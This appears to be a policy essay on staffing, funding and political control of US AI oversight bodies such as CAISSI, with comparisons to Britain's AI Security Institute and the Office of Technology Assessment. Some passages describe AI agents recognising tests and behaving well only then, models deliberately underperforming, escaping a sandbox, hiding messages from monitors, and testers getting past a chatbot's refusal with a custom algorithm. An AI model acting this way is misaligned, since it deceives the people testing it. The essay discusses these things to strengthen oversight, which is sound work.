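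Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models a month and has 30 days to review each. If developers submit five in the same month, three go on sale unreviewed. Competitors often release models close together, so the reviewers would probably fall behind just when several companies were introducing new capabilities. A developer that expected a bad result could also submit its model in a busy month to improve its chances of avoiding review.

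Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, according to Khan. That would give a bad finding much more force. But if the developer could still release the model when the government missed its testing deadline, the government could not block the release until it had finished testing.

The argument for a deadline is that without one, an agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never finishing its review. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but suggests a time-limited extension when the agency runs late. Under a similar rule in American merger law, companies can usually complete a large merger 30 days after notifying the government, unless officials extend the wait by asking for more information.

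Drug approval has a different default. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) misses its target date, the company still can't sell the new drug. Deadlines may still affect the quality of its reviews, though. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before their target dates later had more safety problems than other drugs, but FDA staff disputed the data.

For AI, CAISI could spend the first ten days screening each model, quickly clear those that differ little from models it has already tested, and extend the deadline once, by 30 days, for the rest. If screening cleared three of the five models in the example, CAISI would have time to evaluate the other two. If all five needed a full evaluation, it could finish four within the 60 days. The fifth model's developer could release it to a limited number of customers, without publishing the weights, until CAISI finished.

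## Technical staff and what it takes to hire them

To meet a 30-day review deadline, CAISSI would need enough staff who can judge a frontier model. An overseer's main tasks call for different kinds of knowledge, so these staff would not all be AI researchers.

| Task | What the reviewer has to decide | Who can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a safety framework | Whether the safeguards would work, and whether anyone could prove a broken promise | Alignment researchers for loss of control; biologists and security engineers for misuse; lawyers for the wording |
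| Judging an evaluation | Whether the result supports the developer's conclusion | People who have built and run model tests, with a specialist in the danger concerned |
| Investigating an incident | What happened, and whether it could happen again | Security engineers; alignment researchers who can interpret an agent's reasoning; lawyers to secure the evidence |
| Licensing an auditor | Whether the applicant is independent, and whether its methods would find a dangerous model | Auditors and lawyers for independence; experienced testers for methods |

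Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that gives "significant help" with a biological weapon, and tests for this with 100 exam questions. A lawyer would notice that the framework never defines "significant". A biologist would notice that the questions cover textbook knowledge but not the practical laboratory problems that stop most amateurs. An alignment researcher would ask whether the model had any reason to answer badly on purpose.

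Agents make evaluations harder to judge. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent booked a flight correctly, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). A reviewer has to know to ask for the full record of the agent's steps.

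Testers also need to know how to keep testing after a model refuses a request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. If they had stopped at the refusal, they would have learned little about how well the safeguards hold up against a determined attacker.

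### What a reviewer must know to doubt a clean result

Suppose a developer reports no break-outs in 1,000 test runs of an agent. As in the earlier example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. A reviewer who follows alignment research would ask how often the agent recognised that it was being tested. If it recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 runs show how it would behave in ordinary use. The break-out rate there could be as high as about 3 in 100.

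To estimate how many tests the agent recognised, the reviewer needs to know which details can reveal a test, such as invented company names or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. The agent may not mention in its written reasoning that it recognised a test, but researchers can look inside the model for the pattern of activity that goes with recognising one, weaken that pattern and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. But weakening the pattern can also disturb the model in other ways, so the second result isn't conclusive either.

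An auditor could put "Did the model recognise the test?" on a checklist, but one without the technical background to check the developer's answer would have to accept it.

### Who works at the existing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. In its job advert *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

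CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press reports that staff have been leaving.

The European Commission put the staff of the EU AI Office at more than 125 in 2025. That total includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI, so the number who can test a frontier model is much smaller. The American states gave the work to offices with other duties, so their total headcounts are even less useful for estimating technical staff. California's emergency office has at least recruited from the field. Ziosi and her co-authors disclose that Michael Chen, who contributed to the Carnegie report on SB 53 while at Oxford, has since moved to the office.

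### A million dollars against a civil-service salary

Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. The maximum ordinary US civil-service salary is a little below $200,000. A pending House bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026), would give CAISSI a statutory basis and let it pay some experts up to the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000. A strong engineer paid that maximum would still earn around 70% less than the benchmark.

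However, few of the people in the table above need to be paid the benchmark. Biologists, auditors and most lawyers have fewer offers from AI developers, and judging a model takes less specialised engineering than building one. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000 in 2025, less than many of its staff could earn at a developer, and it still hired more than 100 technical people. It also pays 28.97% of base salary into employees' pensions. It can offer access to unreleased models and direct access to the prime minister's office, which probably matter more to its recruits than the pension.

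Lower pay therefore makes hiring seriously harder for an overseer that needs several leading alignment researchers, but it is a poor reason to have none. The British example also depends on stable political support, because people who accept lower pay in exchange for influence may leave if they lose that influence.

### How much work the FRONTIER Act would create

The bill would require most of the reports described in earlier sections to go to an office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The estimate below assumes ten frontier developers, eight of them large and five of those eight very large. It also assumes that each developer has six reportable incidents and four releases a year, that every developer redacts its public documents, and that six organisations apply to become IVOs. The figures for days per item are guesses.

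| Work | Items a year | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | 32 | 10 | 320 |
| Incident reports | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Full investigations of serious incidents | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| Unredacted frameworks and transparency reports | 48 | 5 | 240 |
| Compliance audit reports | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| IVO assessments and developers' responses | 10 | 30 | 300 |
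| Supplemental IVO reports | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| IVO licence applications | 6 | 60 | 360 |
| **Total** | | | **2,060** |

If each person works 200 days a year, that is about ten full-time reviewers. If the office also repeated one in five IVO assessments, with five people spending three months on each, it would need three more. At an assumed cost of $400,000 per person, including overheads, the 13 staff would cost $5.2 million a year, excluding computing. That is over half of CAISSI's current budget.

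The staffing total depends most on the number of incident reports, which is hard to predict while "loss of control" remains undefined. If developers filed 600 incident reports a year instead of 60, the office would need 13 or 14 more people, though the short first notices that Arnold and Llerena suggest would make that increase smaller.

The July text of the bill on Rep. Lori Trahan's website expressly requires the Under Secretary to review the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers submit, but no other documents. On these assumptions, three people could do that review. An understaffed office could leave the IVO assessments unread without clearly breaking the law, although they would be the most informative documents it received. Congress should require the Under Secretary to review those assessments too.

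The workload would be heaviest at the start. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations after public comment and open two confidential reporting channels. If hiring and security clearance took six months, new staff would start at about the time this work was due.

The bill provides almost no money for this work. Its last four sections, which cover cumulative duties, a yearly report on the IVO market, emergency orders and state laws, authorise no budget or special hiring powers. The only fee in the bill covers the cost of registering large developers, which is mostly paperwork.

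### Special hiring powers

Congress could let an agency hire experts outside the normal process and pay them more. NIST already has some power to do this, but that power was due to expire in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The bill that would have extended it to 2029 did not become law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISSI its own hiring power, but the June text limits it to 15 experts. At the maximum salary, all 15 would cost about $4.4 million a year, or 22% of the $20 million a year that the bill authorises, so CAISSI could reach the limit long before it ran out of money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, offered amendments to remove the limit and raise the budget to $100 million, then withdrew both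 because the right numbers were not yet clear. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, it would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriation.

The bill would also bar any government from using what a developer gave CAISSI to regulate the developer's related activities. The clause makes sense as a way to encourage companies to volunteer for tests. But if CAISSI's experts learned from a developer's files that the developer's biology safeguards did not work, the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, a different official in the same department, could not act on those files. The new office might need its own specialists to obtain the same information again. An exception for evidence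 of catastrophic risk would avoid this duplication, though some developers might then share less.

### Secondments and short tours

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that CAISSI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. This would bring in people with current knowledge and ask them to accept lower pay only for a while. But if tours lasted two years, half the staff would leave every year, and if clearance and training took six months, each person would do only 18 months of full work.

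Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a lasting profession, with stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships that students repay through government service. The scholarships would take several years to produce useful examiners, and would do so only if the government still had jobs for the students when they graduated. The best arrangement is probably for permanent staff to make the judgements and visitors to supply new techniques.

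Developers could also lend staff. Nguyen and colleagues would use company experts to build shared testing tools, and Thomas would put them on the committees that draft an industry body's rules. An engineer on loan from OpenAI could reasonably help build a secure test environment, but shouldn't judge OpenAI's models or see a rival's. US law already allows agencies to borrow people from universities and many nonprofits, which avoids the worst conflicts of interest. A Senate bill introduced in February would expand powers to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

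### Fees on developers

A levy like the one suggested earlier for paying auditors could also pay for public staff. If the eight large developers in the estimate split a $20 million annual budget equally, each would pay $2.5 million a year, or 0.75% of yearly AI spending for a company that just qualified as large. A sliding scale would lower the payment for such a company.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire many more reviewers, and approvals have become much faster. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, and it negotiates those targets with the industry every five years. An AI overseer should take fees from developers without letting them negotiate how quickly it must finish its work.

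### Shared evaluators, contractors and AI tools

California, New York and Illinois could jointly pay for one testing team, since their laws cover many of the same companies. If each contributed $3 million, the total would nearly match CAISSI's budget. The states would have to agree on which models to test first and who may see the results. CAISSI could also exchange staff with friendly foreign institutes under the AI Security and Innovation Act.

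An agency can hire a contractor whose staff earn more than any civil servant. But Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people in frontier safety evaluation, so the contractor may also work for the developer the agency oversees. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels, which would advise the Under Secretary on IVO licences, face a similar problem because many qualified experts would work for licence applicants. Independent biologists and security specialists from national laboratories would be easier to find than independent alignment researchers.

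AI tools can read far more than people can, but METR's experience at OpenAI showed they make errors and may adopt the viewpoint of the agents they study. An overseer can measure part of that risk. Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 transcripts and marks 200 as suspicious. Staff read those and a random 300 of the other 9,800. If they find nothing wrong in the 300, up to about 1% of the unmarked transcripts, or 98, could still contain misbehaviour. That may be acceptable for routine monitoring but not for an investigation in which one hidden message matters. The overseer should also use tools built on a different developer's model, in case a model is lenient towards its own copies. Staff still have to recognise misbehaviour when they read it, so the tools reduce how many people the overseer needs more than how skilled they must be.

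### Moving between developers and overseers

Much of the expertise at Britain's institute comes from former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024, the US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Others have gone the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. According to the disclosures by Ziosi and her co-authors, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy that year, is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's report on frontier AI policy, is at Anthropic.

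None of these moves is evidence of misconduct, and studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers reach opposite conclusions about whether such moves make officials lenient. A clearer practical risk is that a tester who joins a developer knows the government's secret test questions and which weaknesses it never checks. The agency can replace the questions, but the former employee will still know how its tests work.

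Hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest. Federal employees may not take part in decisions that affect their financial interests, so an engineer who still owns OpenAI shares can't examine OpenAI. Employees who must sell their shares can often defer the tax, but that doesn't help if a private company restricts sales.

A proportionate rule in bank supervision bars senior examiners, for a year after leaving, from working for any bank they recently had lead responsibility for examining. An equivalent for frontier AI would let examiners move to universities, nonprofits or developers they had never examined. But with only five very large developers, an examiner who rotated among all of them would be barred from much of the industry for that year. The agency could pay part of the examiner's salary during that time, which would be better than losing good applicants over the restriction.

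### Whether private auditors can replace public experts

If the government struggles to pay for experts, it could leave the technical work to IVOs and employ mainly lawyers and administrators. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing has when the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Supporters of private auditing could answer that government testing doesn't need a large role, because licensed firms can pay market salaries.

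The FRONTIER Act's licensing duties require technical judgement. The Under Secretary must find that an applicant's benchmarks and methods are adequate before granting a licence, and must revoke the licence if advances in technology make those methods obsolete. Suppose an IVO still checks whether agents have recognised a test by reading their written reasoning, but newer models no longer reveal it there. A lawyer could confirm that the IVO had followed its approved plan, but only someone familiar with current research would know that the plan no longer worked.

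The bill does even less to ensure that compliance auditors, who need no licence, have technical expertise. They must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people with expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, that doesn't require any such person to work on the audit itself. Nobody in government has to check an auditor's competence before the developer hires it, so a weak audit might go unnoticed unless someone with technical knowledge examined the report.

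Private auditors can therefore reduce the number of public experts an overseer needs, but the remaining experts must be at least as good as the auditors they judge. These experts would also lose their skills if they only read other people's reports. Repeating one in five IVO assessments would keep them in practice and cost about three of the 13 salaries in the estimate above.

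## Political understanding and political control

Public experts can assess a model correctly and still have little influence on what happens to it. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the Commerce Department forced the company to switch it off in June 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

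Political understanding, as a qualification for staff, means knowing how legislatures make laws and agencies enforce them, what companies, legislators and foreign governments want, and how people will use a finding. Suppose an examiner finds that a new model can break into the software banks use to settle payments. If she understands politics, she sends the Treasury a one-page summary about payments instead of a table of benchmark scores. Concerns like this got attention in 2026. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had not usually dealt with day-to-day AI policy but was receptive when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the danger that Anthropic's Mythos posed to the financial sector.

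Political control is the power of elected officials or their appointees to direct an overseer's staff, findings or publications. The Treasury Secretary would be exercising it by ordering the examiner to hold the report back until after an election, whereas an examiner who chose to hold it back to help her party would be showing party loyalty. Some political control is legitimate. Elected officials should be able to decide how much risk the public should bear, and that cyberattacks are a more urgent subject for testing than biology, but they should not be able to change a test result or hide it because it is inconvenient.

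### Does an overseer need both kinds of knowledge?

The argument that overseers need to understand politics as well as alignment starts from the claim that risk thresholds are value judgments. Suppose a test for hidden sabotage has two possible cut-offs. The lower one catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, while the higher one catches 60% and wrongly flags 2%. Research can measure these rates, but choosing a cut-off, like deciding to halt a model, depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such judgments, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough. Deciding what to test is a value judgment too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

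This claim is sound, but it is at least as good a reason to leave the thresholds to someone voters can remove as to let examiners set them. Examiners mainly need to recognise when they are making a value judgment, so they can point it out to whoever should make it.

The argument also rests on the correct assumption that findings matter only if someone acts on them, but that person need not be an official. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers, yet Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. They list none from CAISI. An overseer whose technical work is useful to developers can therefore have some effect without political help, at least when the repair is cheap.

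Regulated companies don't all lobby for a weak overseer. In June, OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. The story also reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. OpenAI's plan that month would have let CAISI evaluate models but not block them. An official who understood the company's interests could accept its support and still ask Congress for the power to block models.

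The last claim is that technical experts may miss the politics and political staff may miss the risk. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the restrictions on Fable 5 support the point about political staff, because officials withdrew a model over a jailbreak that gave attackers very little. CAISI's history gives less support to the point about technical experts. Chris Fall became its director in April. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He knew how Washington worked and still left after three months, for reasons the administration has not disclosed. Political understanding helps an overseer get its findings used, but gives it little protection from people who can replace its leaders.

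An oversight body therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, but each employee doesn't.

### Softened findings and scarce people

An expert who understands politics well may soften a finding before anyone asks them to. The British government did something similar when BSE, a brain disease, spread among cattle. It assured people for years that beef was safe, then had to announce in 1996 that the disease had probably infected humans. In 2000, a public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that it had been so worried about causing an alarmist overreaction that it reassured people more than the evidence justified. An AI examiner could do the same by changing "the model completed four of the six steps" to "the model gave limited assistance".

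People with both technical and political skills are hard to find. Alignment researchers are already scarce, and few have worked for a legislature. However, they need only a working knowledge of politics, which they can acquire fairly quickly. Since 1973, the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships that place scientists in Congress, usually for a year. Training lawyers in the technical work is harder, because they can't learn in a year to recognise when a model is deliberately underperforming. Cross-training should therefore mostly mean teaching politics to technical staff.

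Mixed teams avoid the need for rare people who have both technical and political skills, but they give a lot of power to whoever writes the summary. Under a simple rule, the technical lead would sign the results, and politically experienced colleagues could change the order and vocabulary but not the numbers or the stated confidence.

Another reply is to separate assessment from decision. After the BSE crisis, the European Union created a food safety authority that assesses risks, while the Commission and national governments decide what to do about them. This is the best protection against assessors softening their findings, because they don't have to defend the decision. But they may answer questions nobody needs answered. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended keeping the two tasks distinct but advised against putting them in separate organisations, partly for this reason.

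In Thomas's proposal, the governors of an industry body would need judgment, political savvy and experience of adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence. Technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would carry out the tests and audits. Such a board could probably resist a developer's lobbyists, but it might not notice that a summary had left out the most important result. The staff who ran the tests would therefore need the right to address the board directly.

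Nobody seems to have tested these arrangements against each other for AI. The best starting point looks like a single body that both assesses and decides, with different people signing the assessment and the decision. This lets examiners learn what decision-makers need, and makes it obvious when a decision departs from the evidence.

### CAISSI's three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Its present name, adopted this autumn, follows Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence". Transformer's sources say that the centre went on testing frontier models as before after the first renaming. The events of 2026 reduced its independence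 more than that renaming did.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a department official as saying that Commerce had decided on someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. If the Post is right, the White House treated relevant experience as evidence of disloyalty. Burns did have a conflict of interest, but an oversight body can usually manage that by keeping staff out of decisions about their former employers.

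Fall took over, then resigned in July. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, who directs NIST and used to be an engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director.

CAISI's public work also shrank. In May it took down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on White House instructions according to the Journal's sources. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The order asked developers to submit models voluntarily for review, but gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the job of designing a classified benchmarking process, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Some officials complained that CAISI was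 already doing this work.

NDTV notes that the centre had published several assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under its original name, it had also published tests of American models, including OpenAI's o1. This matters because a testing centre could mislead the public without making any false statements, by publishing the weaknesses of foreign models and withholding those of American ones.

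In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with each other.

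### Control or influence?

Critics see an attempt to control the centre's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would set policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration increasingly frames model safety as a national security matter, which lets it justify secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

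On the more favourable reading, a small office deep inside NIST has little influence, and moving it closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Britain's institute is evidence for this. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. Ministers have also shaped it, changing "Safety" in its name to "Security" in 2025. But an institute can be close to government and still publish research, as Britain's does.

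CAISSI has moved closer to the White House without many visible benefits. In July it was not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, a White House programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and no larger budget has been announced. Transformer did report that the centre would play a "crucial" role in the administration's voluntary model standards, so its influence may be growing in ways the public cannot see. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered the centre's findings, so the critics go beyond the evidence when they suggest that officials may. But officials have controlled who leads the centre and what it publishes, so outsiders cannot check whether they control anything else.

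### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress used to protect some agencies by giving their commissioners fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. Trump had dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it for him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

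The main argument for the ruling is accountability. If an agency halts a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through, voters know whom to blame. The majority added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. The counterargument is that voters choose a president on many issues at once and may never hear about a test result that officials kept secret, and that a president in a second term doesn't face them again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

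The ruling changes little for CAISSI, which never had such protection. It mainly affects proposals for a stronger successor. The Court relied on the FTC's powers to make binding rules, punish violations and sue, and an AI regulator that could issue licenses, impose fines or order halts would have similar powers. In *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026), Mayer Brown considers it almost certain that the ruling applies to other independent agencies, such as the one that regulates electricity markets. If Congress created the bipartisan licensing commission that ControlAI proposes, a new president could dismiss every commissioner from the other party on the first day and leave their seats empty.

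Civil service law separately protects career staff, and other precedents support those protections. But the legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language about removing subordinates is exceptionally broad and does not exempt career staff. Any plan that relies on career scientists to resist political pressure therefore carries some legal risk.

The Court left two exceptions open. It suggested that the Federal Reserve may be different because of a historical tradition going back to the first national banks, which no AI regulator has. It also said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and distinguished the power to sue from powers that are merely "investigative and informative". Congress could therefore probably set up an office to test models and publish the results, with a head the president can't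 dismiss. That office couldn't fine a developer or halt a model, and it would probably need a committee's subpoena to obtain a model its developer refused to provide.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office much like this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 to advise it on subjects from nuclear waste to medical technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. OTA published about 750 reports, which normally set out policy options without recommending one.

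The Office of Technology Assessment was willing to annoy the president. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, which found little prospect of a near-perfect missile defence, a favourite project of Ronald Reagan's. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn. The office asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it. The office might have responded differently if the president had been able to dismiss its director.

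Congress closed the office. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and wanted to start with Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget did not fund it, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, shut in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that established it.

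In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber argued that the office stayed neutral because it answered to many legislators who disagreed with one another, whereas experts who serve a single president have more reason to tell him what he wants to hear. Neutrality kept the office useful to both parties, but few legislators cared enough about the office to save it. More political skill, such as delivering short answers in time for votes, might have helped, or it might have made no difference to a majority looking for something to cut.

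CAISSI has more powerful supporters than OTA had. OpenAI has lobbied for it, and Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised its research in a letter copied to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety work, argues that putting CAISSI into law would help insulate it from political influence. The pending AI Security and Innovation Act would put it into law. OTA's history suggests that a statute makes an office harder to abolish by memo but doesn't guarantee its funding.

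### Which safeguards still work

A fixed term can't stop a president from dismissing the head of a federal agency that enforces the law, but it can make the dismissal conspicuous, especially if Congress requires written reasons. Presidents might ignore such requirements, however. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

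A duty to publish is more promising, because it protects the findings even if the people who made them lose their jobs. No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so officials could order it to stop reporting. Congress could require the centre to publish, within 60 days of each evaluation, the name of the model, the method, the main result and the reason for withholding anything else. A complete list of tested models would also show whether the centre was publishing only the results that suited the government. The law would have to specify which models the centre must test, or officials could avoid bad news by ordering fewer tests.

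National security secrecy is the obvious loophole in a duty to publish. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what belongs in unclassified ratings, what stays confidential with the developer and what is classified, because classification tends to expand when nobody has set its limits. Enforcement is difficult too. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A duty to publish needs a fixed date and a court that can order compliance quickly.

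Reports to the legislature can cover material that is too sensitive to publish. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that on 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting models, with a classified annex if necessary. Members of a minority party can't compel an answer, but a statute could require every CAISSI evaluation to go to the leading members of both parties on the relevant committees on the same day the Commerce Secretary receives it. Congress already lets several financial regulators, including one inside the Treasury, submit testimony without White House approval. After *Slaughter*, a president might challenge such a rule as interference with his control of the executive branch.

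Splitting appointments between the parties no longer reliably balances a commission that enforces the law. It can still work for a board that oversees research for Congress, as it did at the Office of Technology Assessment, although an evenly divided board may avoid the most contentious subjects. Letting either party's members commission a study would reduce that problem.

An oversight body can also sit outside the president's reach altogether, but each placement exposes it to someone else's pressure.

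| Placement | Can the president dismiss its leaders? | Strongest power | Who else can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Almost certainly | Fining developers and halting models | Congress, through the budget |
| Office of Congress | Probably not | Testing and publishing | The majority in Congress |
| Supervised industry body | No, if the board remains private | Enforcing rules on its members | Developers; the supervising agency |
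| State office | No | Enforcing state law | The governor and legislature; federal preemption |
| Independent nonprofit | No | Publishing what its access agreements allow | Developers and donors |

Thomas argues that an industry body's private board offers the best remaining insulation from political control, because any federal supervisor will now follow the party in power. He recognises that a politicised supervisor could still rewrite the body's rules, so he would limit the supervisor to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts review its changes. These limits would help against a president who wanted to weaken the rules, but not against a board that had grown too friendly with developers.

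States offer another route, and New York is setting up its own testing programme at Binghamton University, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million state partnership. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, so they will not see unreleased models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may serve Congress better than a revived OTA. Its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her, and the office does so much other work for legislators that they would lose a lot by closing it. GAO already has a technology assessment team. A small unit there could receive CAISSI's results, repeat some of its tests and tell both parties when the published version left out something important. The unit would still need a legal right to access the models, since the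 president could otherwise stop CAISSI from sharing them.
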